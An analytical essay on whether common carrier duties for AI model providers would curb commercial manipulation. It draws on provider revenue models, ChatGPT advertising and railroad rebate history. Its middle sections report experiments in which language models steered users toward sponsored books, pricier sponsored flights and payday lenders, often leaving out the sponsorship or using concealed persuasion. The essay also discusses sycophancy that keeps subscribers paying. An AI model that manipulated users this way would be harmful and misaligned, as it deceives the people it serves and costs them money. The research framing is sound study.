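# Would common carrier obligations for AI model providers reduce incentives to manipulate users?

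## What common carriage requires and what AI model providers sell

Common carrier law requires certain businesses, such as railroads and telephone companies, to serve everyone who asks on equal and reasonable terms. Since 2023, some American legal scholars and policy researchers have argued for similar duties on companies that build large AI models and sell access to them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They mainly worry that these companies could squeeze the smaller firms that build products on the models.

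A different worry is that AI companies may manipulate the people who talk to their assistants. More than a billion people now use AI assistants, and they ask them what to buy, whether a rash needs a doctor and which candidate has the better tax plan. The company may earn more from some answers than from others. It might take a commission on products the assistant recommends, or keep subscribers longer if the assistant flatters them. Would duties that lawmakers wrote for railroads and telephone lines also make this manipulation less profitable?

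### Carriers, utilities and net neutrality

A common carrier is a business that the law requires to serve all comers on reasonable terms and without unjust discrimination. Brookings' *Social media companies and common carrier status* treats railroads, ferries and telephone companies as undisputed common carriers. It treats newspapers as undisputed non-carriers, because an editor's choices about what to print make the paper what it is. For cases in between, the law professor Christopher Yoo argues in *What's in a Name?* (2024) that the only legitimate test under the common law is whether a business holds itself out as serving the whole public without bargaining individually with each customer. He rejects several other proposed criteria, including monopoly power.

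"Public utility" is a wider term than "common carrier." In the primer *AI as a Public Utility*, Vanderbilt law professor Sitaraman (2026) counts railroads, airlines, banks and telephone companies alongside the familiar examples of water and electricity, as well as, at one time or another, grain elevators, slaughterhouses and blacksmiths who shod horses. Utility regulation often includes a common carrier's duties, but it can also require much more, such as extending service to remote places or keeping it running without interruption.

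Net neutrality, the narrowest of the three ideas, holds that companies selling internet access should not control how customers use the network or discriminate among the websites and services that reach customers through it. The Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* (2025) explains that the Federal Communications Commission could impose such rules only while it classified broadband as a common carrier service, and that in January 2025 a federal appeals court held that the statute does not allow that classification. The federal rules barred blocking and discrimination but did not set subscription prices. California, Washington and New York have their own net neutrality rules.

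### The three carrier duties, and structural separation

The duty to serve requires a carrier to accept any lawful customer who meets its published terms. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications*, a carrier must provide service "upon reasonable request". So a mobile network cannot turn a customer away because it objects to what she might say on the phone, and a railroad cannot refuse a passenger because of his politics. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) notes that English courts held innkeepers to a similar duty from at least the fourteenth century. England also regulated ferries and capped their charges, according to Justia's summary of the Supreme Court case *Munn v. Illinois*.

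The nondiscrimination duty requires a carrier to give similarly situated customers the same price, speed and quality. Two florists who buy the same telephone service pay the same rate and get the same quality of line, even if the phone company owns one of the shops. The U.S. Code does allow a carrier to charge differently for day and night calls, or for press and government messages, so long as the classes are reasonable, but it forbids any "undue or unreasonable preference" for a particular person, group or place. Carriers must also file their prices and keep them open to public inspection, so one florist can find out what the other pays.

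Under price regulation, a public authority controls what a provider may charge or earn. In many American states, for example, a commission has to approve household electricity rates. Price regulation serves a different purpose from the nondiscrimination duty, because a company can overcharge all its customers equally.

Structural separation keeps a provider out of businesses that depend on its network, or confines them to a separate company. It is not a carrier duty, though lawmakers often consider the two together. Under a separation rule, the owner of a town's only covered market could rent out stalls but could not run a fruit stall, because an owner who sells fruit has a reason to give competing fruit sellers the worst spots. Under a nondiscrimination duty, the owner still has that reason but is penalized for acting on it. Separation removes the reason, but it also rules out whatever the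 owner might have done well as a fruit seller. In AI policy, separation usually appears as the stricter option. *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology* (Ramzanali, 2025) places it after nondiscrimination rules, for use if necessary. *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's list of its papers, includes proposals for structural separation for cloud computing and a "Glass-Steagall for AI", named after the 1933 law that split ordinary banking from dealing in securities.

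### The layers of the AI business

Analysts usually divide the AI industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. Each layer depends on the ones before it. Cloud companies fill data centers with chips and rent out the computing power. Model providers use that power to train general-purpose AI models, and applications put a model to a particular use. In Ramzanali and Rajan's example, ChatGPT is an application that runs on OpenAI's GPT models, which OpenAI trained largely on Nvidia chips in Microsoft's data centers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft each work in all four layers, designing chips, renting out computing power, offering models and controlling important applications.

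A model provider can sell its model in two ways. It can offer the public an assistant built on the model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, or it can charge other companies for access through an API, which lets their software send requests to the model and receive answers. A startup that makes a medical diagnostics tool will normally use an API, since training its own model could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. According to the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, three providers received 88% of spending on API access in 2025, with Anthropic at 40%, OpenAI at 27% and Google at 21%.

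Some developers instead publish the model itself, as a file of numerical "weights" that anyone can download and run. The developer of such an open-weight model has much less to withhold, because users can run it without sending their requests to the developer. Ramzanali and Rajan point out that licence terms could still treat some users worse than others.

### How far AI models resemble utilities

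Sitaraman describes the test for deciding which businesses were utilities as analogical, closer to spotting a family resemblance. There was never a checklist, but he finds that some features recur.

Utilities tend to be inputs to other activities, as electricity is to a bakery, and AI models share this feature. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) report in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* that nine out of ten companies in the summer 2025 class of the startup incubator Y Combinator had built their business around AI from the start, and that nearly all of them depended on the three big providers.

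Utilities also tend to sell services rather than goods. Customers cannot trade a service among themselves, and Sitaraman thinks this gives the seller a kind of power over them. API access to a model is such a service, while a downloaded open-weight model looks more like a good.

The last feature is the one to argue about. In a typical utility something limits how well competition works, and Sitaraman lists four such conditions, any one of which may be enough:

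- **Natural monopoly or oligopoly**, where one firm or a few can serve the whole demand most efficiently. Training a model costs a great deal and answering one more request costs little, which pushes in this direction, and three firms with 88% of the spending do look like an oligopoly. But OpenAI had half of that market at the end of 2023 and 27% in 2025, and water companies do not lose customers like that. Ramzanali and Rajan reply that the result may be a "serial monopoly", in which each leader exploits its months at the top and small leads compound. That could happen, but the market shares so far fit ordinary rivalry at least as well.
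- **Network effects**, where the service gains value as more people use it. A telephone is useless to its only owner. An assistant is not, so this condition seems weak.
- **Interconnection**, where firms in the same layer have to link up, as national postal services do. AI models can work perfectly well without it.
- **Functional monopoly**, where a firm has an effective monopoly over some users at the point of sale, or because switching is costly. Software developers can often switch. Windsurf, a coding tool, lets its users choose among more than 20 models. The condition arguably fits an individual better, if she has told one assistant about her health, her work and her marriage over two years and would have to start again with another.

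On this reading, AI models share the first two features and arguably the third. Yoo's narrower test for common carriers also gives a mixed result. A provider that posts API prices and accepts anyone with a credit card is holding itself out to the public, while one that negotiates terms with a large corporation is bargaining individually. Unlike a telephone line, an assistant composes its answers, so in that respect it is more like a newspaper.

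### Two kinds of customer

A model provider sells to application developers through its API and to people who use its own assistant. A law can fully protect the developers without protecting the assistant's users.

Suppose a travel startup buys access to a model. The provider accepts it as a customer, charges it the same price as other startups and answers its requests just as fast, so the provider has met its carrier duties to the startup. Meanwhile, a woman planning a week in Lisbon asks the provider's own assistant for a quiet hotel. The assistant suggests one that pays the provider a commission, without mentioning the commission or the better hotel next door.

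Extending the duties to the traveller would not obviously help her. The provider did serve her, and it treated her the same as everyone else, since every traveller who asks gets the same biased answer. A cap on the price of her subscription would not affect the commission. The hotel next door has a grievance too, but it buys nothing from the provider, so only a rule about the answers themselves, not a duty toward customers, would cover it.

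Current proposals mostly aim to protect startups. The neutrality rule that Ramzanali and Rajan recommend would forbid unjust discrimination among API customers, and their case study is a company that lost access to a model. Ramzanali and Wheeler similarly argue that unequal treatment of developers stifles innovation, which harms users. This focus is consistent with the older law. Sitaraman stresses that some of the field's goals concern businesses abusing other businesses. The goals he lists range from reliable service and fair prices to universal access and the health of democracy, but they don't include honest advice, perhaps because most of the industries he lists never gave advice. Jacobin's *Treat AI Like a Public Utility*, from July 2025, starts from lost jobs and dangerous capabilities, but it doesn't focus on the manipulation of users either.

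### What counts as manipulation

Manipulation is influence that gets around a person's judgment, usually covertly and for someone else's benefit, whereas honest persuasion works through that judgment. An assistant that urges a man to show a doctor the mole on his back, and gives reasons he can check, is legitimately trying to change his mind. Newspapers do the same in labeled editorials. One test for manipulation is whether the influence would still work if the person knew how it worked. The woman in Lisbon would probably look at other hotels if she knew about the commission. The test is rough, because people know why supermarkets put sweets beside the till and buy them anyway.

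A model can learn to manipulate users during training without anyone at the company intending it. A company that benefits from this behavior has less incentive to look for it and remove it.

An assistant can manipulate a user by persuading her to do something that leaves her worse off and someone else better off, such as keeping an expensive insurance policy she had meant to drop. Cancellations can also be borderline. When a user asks to end her subscription, the assistant might accurately list three features she would lose and offer her a month at half price. Shops do this every day, and few people would call it manipulation. Most people would call it manipulation if the assistant chose its reasons based on what she had told it about being lonely.

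Favoritism here means steering users toward products, firms or views for reasons other than the user's interest, and self-preferencing is favoritism toward the provider's own products. Utility lawyers also use "favoritism" for a different wrong, in which a carrier gives one customer a better deal than another. An adviser who recommends a hotel to earn a commission shows favoritism in the first sense. Cases are harder to judge when the self-interested answer is also a good one. For example, a user asks an assistant for a calendar app, and it names the one its own maker sells, which does work best with the assistant. The advice is sound, but the maker built both products and may have made sure that no other calendar works as well.

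Sycophancy is telling users what pleases them instead of what is accurate or useful. A clear example is an assistant that calls a doomed business plan brilliant when the user is about to put his savings into it. The case is less clear when a beginner shares her first short story, asks for encouragement, and gets somewhat more praise than the story deserves. That is roughly what she asked for, and she may even know the praise is inflated. It is hard to say that the praise bypassed her judgment, though the provider still gains if it brings her back.

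## How model providers earn money and when manipulation pays

Who pays a provider, and for what, determines whether it gains by flattering users or steering them to a particular hotel. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists advertising, consumer subscriptions, enterprise offerings and usage-based APIs as sources of income. A provider could also take a commission on what people buy through its assistant.

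### Profit from one user in one month

Leaving enterprise contracts aside, a provider's monthly profit from one user is roughly:

Profit = (subscription fee × chance that she stays) + (ad revenue per message × messages) + (commission × purchases through the assistant) + (token price × tokens) − cost of serving her

Providers bill API customers by the token, a short chunk of text that is often a word or part of one. Most of these terms are zero for any particular user. For example, a free user pays no fee, and someone who only chats buys no tokens.

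The subscription term rises when the user becomes more likely to stay. Sycophancy can make her more likely to stay, whether the company plans it or training on user approval produces it by accident. Pressuring her when she tries to cancel can have the same effect. Self-preferencing may also raise the term, because a user who keeps her appointments in the provider's own calendar will find it harder to leave. Steering her toward a sponsor's hotel doesn't raise the term, and lowers it if she notices and minds.

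A flat fee also makes extra use a cost to the provider. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and sends 300 messages, each of which costs the provider one cent (an invented figure). The provider keeps $17, or $16.50 if she sends 50 more messages. The most profitable subscriber pays every month and rarely uses the service, so a flat-fee provider has no direct reason to prolong conversations.

A subscription provider may have an indirect incentive to encourage longer conversations. If 90% of subscribers renew each month, a subscriber pays for ten months on average and brings in $170. If a more flattering assistant raised renewals to 92%, the average would rise to twelve and a half months, and a subscriber would bring in about $206 even after the cost of 50 extra messages a month. The longer subscription is worth far more than the extra messages cost, so the provider would benefit from paying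 for longer conversations if they kept people subscribed.

Advertising can make the extra messages profitable in themselves. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) reports that advertisers in ChatGPT pay per thousand views or per click, through an auction that also weighs how well the ad fits the conversation. The price of a thousand views fell from $60 to $25 within weeks, according to *OpenAI pitches ChatGPT ads at Cannes as CPM collapses* (Stan, June 2026). At $25, one view earns 2.5 cents. With an ad beside every message, each message would earn 1.5 cents more than it costs in the example above. With an ad beside one message in five, each would earn half a cent on average, which is less than it costs. Advertising therefore rewards longer conversations, and the flattery that prolongs them, only if the ads are frequent or expensive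 enough.

Charging advertisers per click rather than per view also gives the provider a reason to favor their products in its answers, because a favorable answer can bring more clicks. An advertiser who pays per view owes the same amount whatever the assistant writes above the ad.

Commissions reward favoritism and harmful persuasion most directly, since the provider earns nothing unless the user buys a product that carries a commission. Flattery does little to increase commissions, except perhaps by making the user more trusting. The tools for collecting commissions already exist or nearly do. Qiu and Mei list checkout features that OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity have built around their assistants.

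Token revenue grows with the length of requests and answers, so a wordy model brings in more than a terse one, at least until developers notice the higher cost. It does not depend on what the developers' own customers buy or believe. Favoritism can still raise it when a model writes software, because the model chooses which outside services the software will call and could choose its maker's API. The carrier duties that scholars now propose protect API customers, so they mainly affect token revenue. Ad and commission revenue comes from businesses that want to reach the assistant's users.

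### What persuasion is worth per purchase

The best evidence concerns purchases. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments with 2,012 American e-book readers. Each participant browsed a catalog of 5,495 Kindle titles and chose one to receive. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so the sponsored books were on average no better than the rest, and a person choosing blindly would pick one 20% of the time.

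Some participants used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. The others talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. One chat group saw the sponsored books first, with neutral descriptions. In three other chat groups, the researchers instructed the model to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. One of these three groups also saw a warning and "Sponsored" labels, and in another the researchers also told the model to hide what it was doing.

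| Set-up | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, active persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, persuasion with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Participants named the books they thought the system had promoted. The detection score is the share of their answers that were correct, and anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

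Replacing search with chat made little difference, since the gap between 22.4% and 26.8% could easily be chance. Instructing the models to persuade made a very large difference, and all five were about equally good at it. They seldom lied outright. They praised the sponsored books, matched them to what the person had said about herself, and described the other books briefly and flatly or added caveats. People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the model talked down the alternatives, but the models chose their own tactics, so this is only a correlation.

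The drop from 61.2% to 55.5% with labels was not statistically significant. A rough test for ordinary persuasion is whether an influence still works when people know about it. This result does not show that the influence passes, because participants in this group did not really know how it worked. The labels disclosed which books had a sponsor, but not that the model was running down the other books, and about two thirds of the answers on the detection score were still wrong or missing.

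The experiment also found that chat did not raise sales as the researchers had expected it to, which matters for estimating the profit from manipulation. After choosing, participants could keep the book or take $1 in cash. Only 30% to 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues infer that the models created real conviction, because people exposed to persuasion stood by their choices as often as people who were not. But the question may have been too blunt to show much, since most people preferred a dollar to a book that cost $7.40 on average, whatever had led them to it. Either way, persuasion changed which book people picked but did not make them want a book more.

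Suppose a provider earns a $1 commission whenever someone buys a sponsored product through its assistant. Out of 1,000 purchases, it would earn $268 with placement in chat and $612 with active persuasion, a difference of $344. This treats every choice in the experiment as a sale. If only about 35% of those choices became sales, as the dollar test suggests, the difference would shrink to about $120. Concealed persuasion would add about $140 before the same discount, so a provider that concealed its persuasion would give up more than half of the gain.

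These numbers could be too high or too low for real shopping. Participants spent none of their own money, and people are presumably more careful about a laptop or a loan than about a free novel. But a real advertiser would pay to reach the people most likely to want its product, rather than sponsor books at random.

### What holds a provider back

The most obvious risk of manipulation for a provider is losing users' trust. At the end of the experiment, Salvi and colleagues revealed which books they had marked as sponsored and let participants choose again between the book and the dollar. The share choosing the book fell by about five percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups and by 3.2 points in the chat placement group, but barely changed in the search group. People seem to resent steering more when it comes from something they have been talking to, although most of those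 who first chose the book chose it again.

Even mild resentment could be expensive for a subscription business. The subscriber from the earlier example is worth about $170 over the months she is likely to stay. If she buys three things a month through the assistant, persuasion earns the provider an extra $1.03 from her each month. The provider loses money if persuasion drives away more than one such subscriber in 165. A free user is worth much less, so the provider risks less by annoying him.

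This calculation assumes that people find out about the manipulation. Only 22.3% of participants who faced open persuasion without labels noticed any bias, and only 14.6% of those who faced concealed persuasion did. Users won't cancel over steering they haven't noticed, so for a well-known company the bigger danger may be a journalist or former employee who discovers it and makes it public.

Competition likewise restrains a provider when users can compare answers and switch. A software developer can run the same request through three models and compare the results, but someone who asks for a quiet hotel in Lisbon sees one answer and will find it harder to switch even if she grows suspicious.

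The law is somewhat more effective against concealment. The Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive practices in American commerce, and Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Ads in AI Chatbots?* that the FTC considers it deceptive to present a ranking as objective when payment decides the order. A hidden commission on the Lisbon hotel would probably be deceptive by that standard. But a company can usually comply by adding a label. In the e-book experiment, 55.5% of people chose a sponsored book despite the labels. At $1 a purchase, that would still bring in $287 more per thousand people than placement alone.

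### What models do with a hint from the company

Salvi and colleagues gave their models an order. A company might only hint at what it wants, and the result then depends partly on how the model interprets the hint. Wu and colleagues tested this on 23 models, each acting as a travel site's booking assistant. The instructions named some airlines that paid the site a commission and asked the model to favor them, without insisting. When a user asked for a flight, the model could recommend a sponsored one or a similar flight for about half the price.

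Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive, sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. Newer models have since replaced these, so the differences between companies are probably more informative than any single rate. The models also recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of users who seemed rich and 49% of those who seemed poor.

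In a second test, many models brought up the sponsored flight even though the user had already picked another airline. They did not misstate its price or duration, but on average they left out the sponsorship 65% of the time. In a third test, the user was in financial trouble and the sponsors were payday lenders, which make small loans at very high cost. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never suggested the lenders, while the nine other models in this test did so in more than 60% of trials.

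*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026), which repeated the study later in the year, found that raising the commission from 1% to 20% shifted GPT-3.5 Turbo's recommendations by at most seven points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 shifted them by about 80. A model maximizing the site's profit would have responded to both. It seems more likely that the models were following a cue in their instructions and checking whether the user could afford the ticket. If so, the profit calculation applies to the people who write the instructions and train the model, and any rule that works through incentives has to reach them.

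Telling a model to serve only the customer does not always work, either. When Wu and colleagues gave models this instruction, most recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly recommended it more, often in more than 90% of trials.

Maier and colleagues ran their replication on ten downloadable models and two older OpenAI models. The downloadable models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials on average and the OpenAI models in 53%, which broadly confirms the original finding. The exact rates are uncertain because another model classified each reply, and the sponsored share of the same thousand replies was 47%, 65% or 71% depending on which model classified them.

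The best defense tested for users was a single sentence asking for a neutral comparison table of all the flights and then the cheapest acceptable one. It cut sponsored recommendations to 1.0% for the ten downloadable models and to zero for the two from OpenAI, whichever judge was used. Telling the model to disregard any instruction to favor sponsors left the rate at 3.7% among the downloadable models. Asking it to act as an independent travel adviser left the rate at 20.1%, perhaps because some models took this as role-play.

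This result is somewhat encouraging, but the most effective sentence also told the model to pick the cheapest flight, which nearly determines the answer. There is no such rule for choosing a doctor or a novel, and users must already suspect a problem to add the sentence. Maier and colleagues hope that schools will teach people to ask this way and that comparison sites will develop for assistants as they did for airfares, but they accept that neither would help borrowers in distress. The ten downloadable models they tested suggested payday lenders in 958 of 1,000 trials, and the two OpenAI models did so in all 200 of theirs.

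### Advertising in ChatGPT

Those experiments show what models can do under researchers' instructions, not what any company does with its own assistant. The largest live case is ChatGPT, where OpenAI began testing ads on February 9, 2026, for logged-in American adults on the free plan and on Go, its cheap subscription. More expensive plans have no ads. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), free users can also turn off ads by accepting fewer messages a day. This trade-off reflects how profit depends on usage, since somebody has to cover the cost of each message.

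OpenAI labels the ads and places them below the answer. It chooses them based on the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and reactions to ads, and gives advertisers only totals, such as the number of views. It shows no ads to users it believes are under 18, and none near conversations about health or politics.

ChatGPT's advertising business has grown quickly, reaching Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea by August 11. At the end of that month, OpenAI announced that it had tens of thousands of advertisers and $1 billion in annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year). Sarah Friar, the company's finance chief, said the rate was $2 billion before the holidays and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). Even $3 billion over a full year would be less than a tenth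 of the roughly $35 billion in revenue that OpenAI has projected for 2026.

$3 billion spread over more than a billion weekly users is less than $3 per person per year. An extra dollar a month per user from commissions would be several times that, and losing a free user costs the company very little. So the company has a stronger incentive to manipulate free users than subscribers, and less reason to hold back.

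Advertisers are also putting pressure on OpenAI. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reports that, days before the August announcement, advertising agencies complained publicly that they saw no results from ChatGPT ads. The Information's *OpenAI Accelerates Ad Sprint With Meta Hires, Slashed Prices* describes how OpenAI has cut prices and released new tools for advertisers. Advertisers who are unhappy with a box below the answer may ask for something more effective, and promotion within the answer itself worked in the e-book experiment.

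OpenAI promises, under the heading "answer independence," that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers and that it optimizes those answers for what is most helpful to the user. Nothing in the research described here contradicts this promise.

The evidence for it is thin, though. In March OpenAI reported that the ads had no effect on its measures of consumer trust, that users rarely dismissed them and that they were becoming more relevant, but it published no figures. Trust would be a poor measure of steering anyway, because people who don't notice they are being steered go on trusting the assistant. They might not notice worse answers either, since a model that worked personalized ads into its replies lost only about 2% on certain benchmarks, according to *Ads that Talk Back* (2024).

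A better test would compare answers directly. Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as the chance that the assistant recommends a product under some commercial arrangement, minus the chance that it would do so without one. OpenAI could estimate this by asking ChatGPT the same thousand questions about meal kits with and without the meal-kit company's campaign. Outsiders can see only the answers given with the campaign, and would need OpenAI's cooperation, or a legal right to it, to get the others.

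OpenAI's promise is also clearest about ads. The company says more generally that answers will stay "independent and unbiased", which ought to cover its own products too, but its explanation of answer independence deals only with advertisers. Qiu and Mei treat self-preferencing, for which nobody pays, as separate from paid advertising.

### Providers that refuse advertising

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic has a policy against advertising in Claude. According to Qiu and Mei, Claude will show no sponsored links beside conversations, advertisers will not influence its responses, and it will not include third-party product placements that the user did not ask for. Anthropic uses this policy in its marketing. Its first Super Bowl campaign mocked OpenAI's move into advertising, according to the Chinese report *ChatGPT 广告年化收入运行率已达 10 亿美元* (杨, 2026).

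Other companies fall in between. Perplexity sells products through its assistant but says that advertisers cannot pay to appear in its product listings. Microsoft puts ads below Copilot's answers, with a line explaining how each relates to the conversation. In some markets, Google places ads within the AI summaries at the top of its search results. Meta has not disclosed any paid placement inside its assistant's replies, but it may use what people tell the assistant to choose the ads they see on its other platforms.

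An ad-free policy eliminates advertising revenue, and Anthropic's ban on unrequested placements removes much of the incentive to steer purchases. Providers still earn money from subscriptions and token usage. A provider that relies on subscriptions gains when the assistant's flattery keeps a user subscribed, and it can also gain by recommending its own products, which a ban on third-party placements does not cover.

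A company can also drop such a policy whenever it wants. Salvi and colleagues point out that companies now experimenting with sponsored content once called advertising in chat "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort".

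## Equal terms for customers: railroads and access to AI models

A legal duty would be harder to abandon than an advertising policy. The most detailed proposal for AI is a nondiscrimination duty that would protect a model provider's API customers. American lawmakers tried from 1887 to 1906 to make the same duty work on railroads.

### Why railroads gave secret rebates

A railroad has to lay track, buy cars and build terminals before it can carry any freight, as a Cato Institute reappraisal of Standard Oil points out, and these large costs barely change with the amount of freight. So even a shipper who gets a large discount adds to the railroad's profit if he pays more than the small extra cost of hauling his goods.

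Suppose a railroad's published rate is $1.00 a barrel and the extra cost of hauling a barrel is 30 cents (all the figures in this example are invented). One large refiner ships 1,000 barrels a day, and a dozen small ones together ship another 1,000. The large refiner threatens to use a competing line unless he gets a rate of 60 cents. If the railroad refuses, it loses his business and earns $700 a day from the small refiners. If it gives only him the discount, it earns $1,000. If it has to give everyone the discount, it earns $600, so it would do better to lose the large refiner's business.

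The discount gave the favored shipper an advantage only while other shippers didn't get it, and secrecy was the easiest way to keep it from them. The railroad billed everyone at the published rate, then quietly gave the favored shipper a partial refund, called a rebate.

Similar reasoning led railroads to charge more for short hauls than for long ones. Railroads competed for long routes but not for short ones, according to the National Archives' *Interstate Commerce Act (1887)*, so they cut rates only between places where the shipper had a choice. In *Railroads*, the Harvard economist Ripley (1912) describes a merchant in Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania, who bought a carload of potatoes in Rochester, New York. Freight to Philadelphia cost $48, while freight to Wilkes-Barre, 143 miles nearer, cost $60. The merchant booked the car to Philadelphia and unloaded it at Wilkes-Barre on the way. A few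 days later the railroad billed him for the $12 difference.

### Who gained from Standard Oil's rebates

The most famous rebates went to Standard Oil, John D. Rockefeller's refining company. They began in 1868, according to *Were Standard Oil's Rebates and Drawbacks Cost Justified?* (Crane, 2012). In some later years the company also received drawbacks, which were payments on oil that its competitors shipped.

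In 1871 the major railroads planned to go further, through a venture called South Improvement that would favor one large refiner in each of four refining centers. In Crane's illustration, the nominal rate was $2.00 a barrel. The favored refiner would get back 50 cents on every barrel it shipped and 50 cents on every barrel an independent refiner shipped. If the two shipped equal amounts, the favored refiner would pay $1.00 a barrel after refunds and its rival $2.00. In return, the favored refiners would divide their shipments among the railroads in agreed shares, so no railroad would need to cut its rates to win business.

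A revolt in the oil regions ended the scheme in March 1872, before any oil had moved under it. Standard Oil still bought all but three or four of Cleveland's 35 to 40 refineries at about that time. The Cato Institute reappraisal argues that critics can cite only a threat, because the contract never operated. Crane replies that the threat was enough. Rockefeller told the other refiners about the rebates when he urged them to sell.

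On March 25, 1872, the railroads signed an agreement with the oil men to charge rates "on a basis of perfect equality to all shippers". *Laying the Foundations of a Trust*, a chapter of Ida Tarbell's 1904 history of Standard Oil, cites a statement by Rockefeller's partner Henry Flagler that the company received a rebate of 25 cents a barrel from April 1, a week after the agreement, to November 15 of that year.

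Historians still dispute what the railroads were paying for, but one answer is that Standard Oil saved them money. According to Crane, Lake Shore Railroad executives claimed that a guarantee of sixty carloads of oil a day would let them run trains carrying only oil and cut the round trip from Cleveland to New York from thirty days to ten. They said the railroad would then need 600 cars instead of 1,800, and $300,000 of investment instead of $900,000. Standard Oil also supplied tank cars, loaded them and took on the risk of fire. Econlib (2013) defends even the drawbacks, arguing that Standard Oil had also lowered the average cost of carrying its rivals' oil and deserved a share of the savings.

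Granitz and Klein (1996), in *Monopolization by "Raising Rivals' Costs"*, argue instead that Standard Oil policed a cartel among the railroads by moving its shipments from one line to another so that each kept its agreed share. The railroads rewarded it by charging other refiners more, which kept new ones out. Standard Oil's power over prices vanished whenever the railroad cartel broke down, which would be odd if its strength had come from efficiency alone. Klein (2012), in *The “Hub-and-Spoke” Conspiracy that Created the Standard Oil Monopoly*, adds that nearly everyone now accepts that the preferential rates were crucial to the company's growth.

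Crane thinks both accounts are partly right, and he seems to be correct. Standard Oil did save the railroads money, but nobody has shown that the rebates matched the savings. Standard Oil could not fill sixty cars a day without other refiners' oil. One drawback is especially hard to explain as a fee for services. The New York Central paid Standard Oil 18 cents a barrel for handling independents' oil in its warehouses, plus 10% of the freight rate that Standard Oil itself nominally paid. The second payment stayed the same even if the railroad gave an independent refiner a secret discount, so the railroad would have borne the whole discount.

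A ban on rebates would therefore have stopped both payments for suppressing competition and some discounts that Standard Oil had earned. An AI law would face the same difficulty, since a customer that sends a large, steady stream of requests may be cheaper to serve.

### What the laws of 1887, 1903 and 1906 changed

The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 required railroads to print their rates, keep them in every depot for public inspection and give ten days' notice before raising them. It prohibited a railroad from charging one shipper more than another for a like service "under substantially similar circumstances and conditions", whether by rebate, drawback or any other device. It also forbade undue preference for any person, company, place or type of traffic. Under similar circumstances, a railroad could not charge more in total for a short haul than for a longer one over the same line in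 the same direction. Offenders risked a fine of up to $5,000 per offense and owed damages to the shippers they had injured.

The railroads kept paying rebates anyway. Ripley reports that Wisconsin's accountants examined the books of the lines crossing the state and found $7 million in direct rebates for 1897 to 1903, more than half of it paid by the Chicago and Northwestern.

The main weakness was that violations were hard to prove. To win a conviction, the government had to show that a railroad had given an allowance to one shipper but not to others with the same sort of traffic in similar conditions. It almost never could, and Ripley counts fewer than twenty convictions in almost twenty years. If each had brought the maximum fine for a single offense, the total would have been under $100,000, while Wisconsin's railroads alone were paying about $1 million in rebates every year.

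Two Supreme Court decisions in 1897 weakened the law further. Gordon's *Elkins Act 32 Stat. 847 (1903)* describes how they took away much of the power of the Interstate Commerce Commission, which the Act had created. In one, the Alabama Midland case, the Court accepted that competition at the more distant town could make the circumstances dissimilar. This excused many of the cases that the clause on short hauls was meant to stop, because railroads charged less for the longer haul mainly where they had competitors. Congress removed the phrase about similar circumstances from that clause in 1910.

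The Act also banned pooling, in which competing railroads shared traffic or revenue so that none had to cut rates. Without pools, each railroad still had to compete for large shippers, and the first to stop paying rebates risked losing them. A traffic manager told the Commission that the railroads had all resolved to stop cutting rates for packed meats at New Year 1901, but had started again about two weeks later.

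By 1903 the railroads wanted a stronger law, both to save money and, in Gordon's account, to protect themselves from the demands of the big industrial trusts. The Elkins Act of that year made any departure from the published rate an offense in itself, so a prosecutor only had to compare the filed rate with the amount the shipper had paid. The Act made railroad companies liable, whereas the old law had covered only individuals, and it punished shippers for accepting rebates. A railroad could refuse a large customer's demand for a rebate, knowing that the customer and competing railroads also risked prosecution.

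Prosecutions followed, and between October 1905 and March 1907 the government collected $586,000 in fines for rebating, not counting the Standard Oil cases. Nearly $300,000 of that came from the American Sugar Refining Company. Several men went to jail for three to six months. An agent of the sugar trust wrote that in some cases shippers would "have to take our medicine and look pleasant." The government could still lose under the simpler test. A judge fined Standard Oil $29 million by counting every carload as a separate offense, but the case failed on appeal, partly because the government could not prove that the railroad had filed a higher rate and that the company had knowingly paid less.

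Rebates probably fell, but much of the evidence consists of prosecutions, which measure enforcement better than decline. Ripley judged in 1912 that rebates were under control but "far from being eradicated", though a few pages later he wrote that the law had practically eliminated favoritism toward individual shippers.

Railroads had also favored some customers in other ways. Investigators found that 108 firms had special rates on the Southern Pacific, and many of them received the money as refunds on claims for damaged goods. The Hocking Valley Railroad let one coal company run up $2.4 million in unpaid freight charges, in effect a very large loan. The New York Central paid exorbitant rates for advertisements in a theatrical publication to win the business of a touring theater company.

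The Hepburn Act of 1906 covered more of these side payments by extending the law to terminals, switches, storage and refrigeration, as well as oil pipelines. When a shipper complained, the Commission could now set a maximum rate that took effect within about a month unless a court intervened. That reduced what a railroad could earn from shippers who had no alternative.

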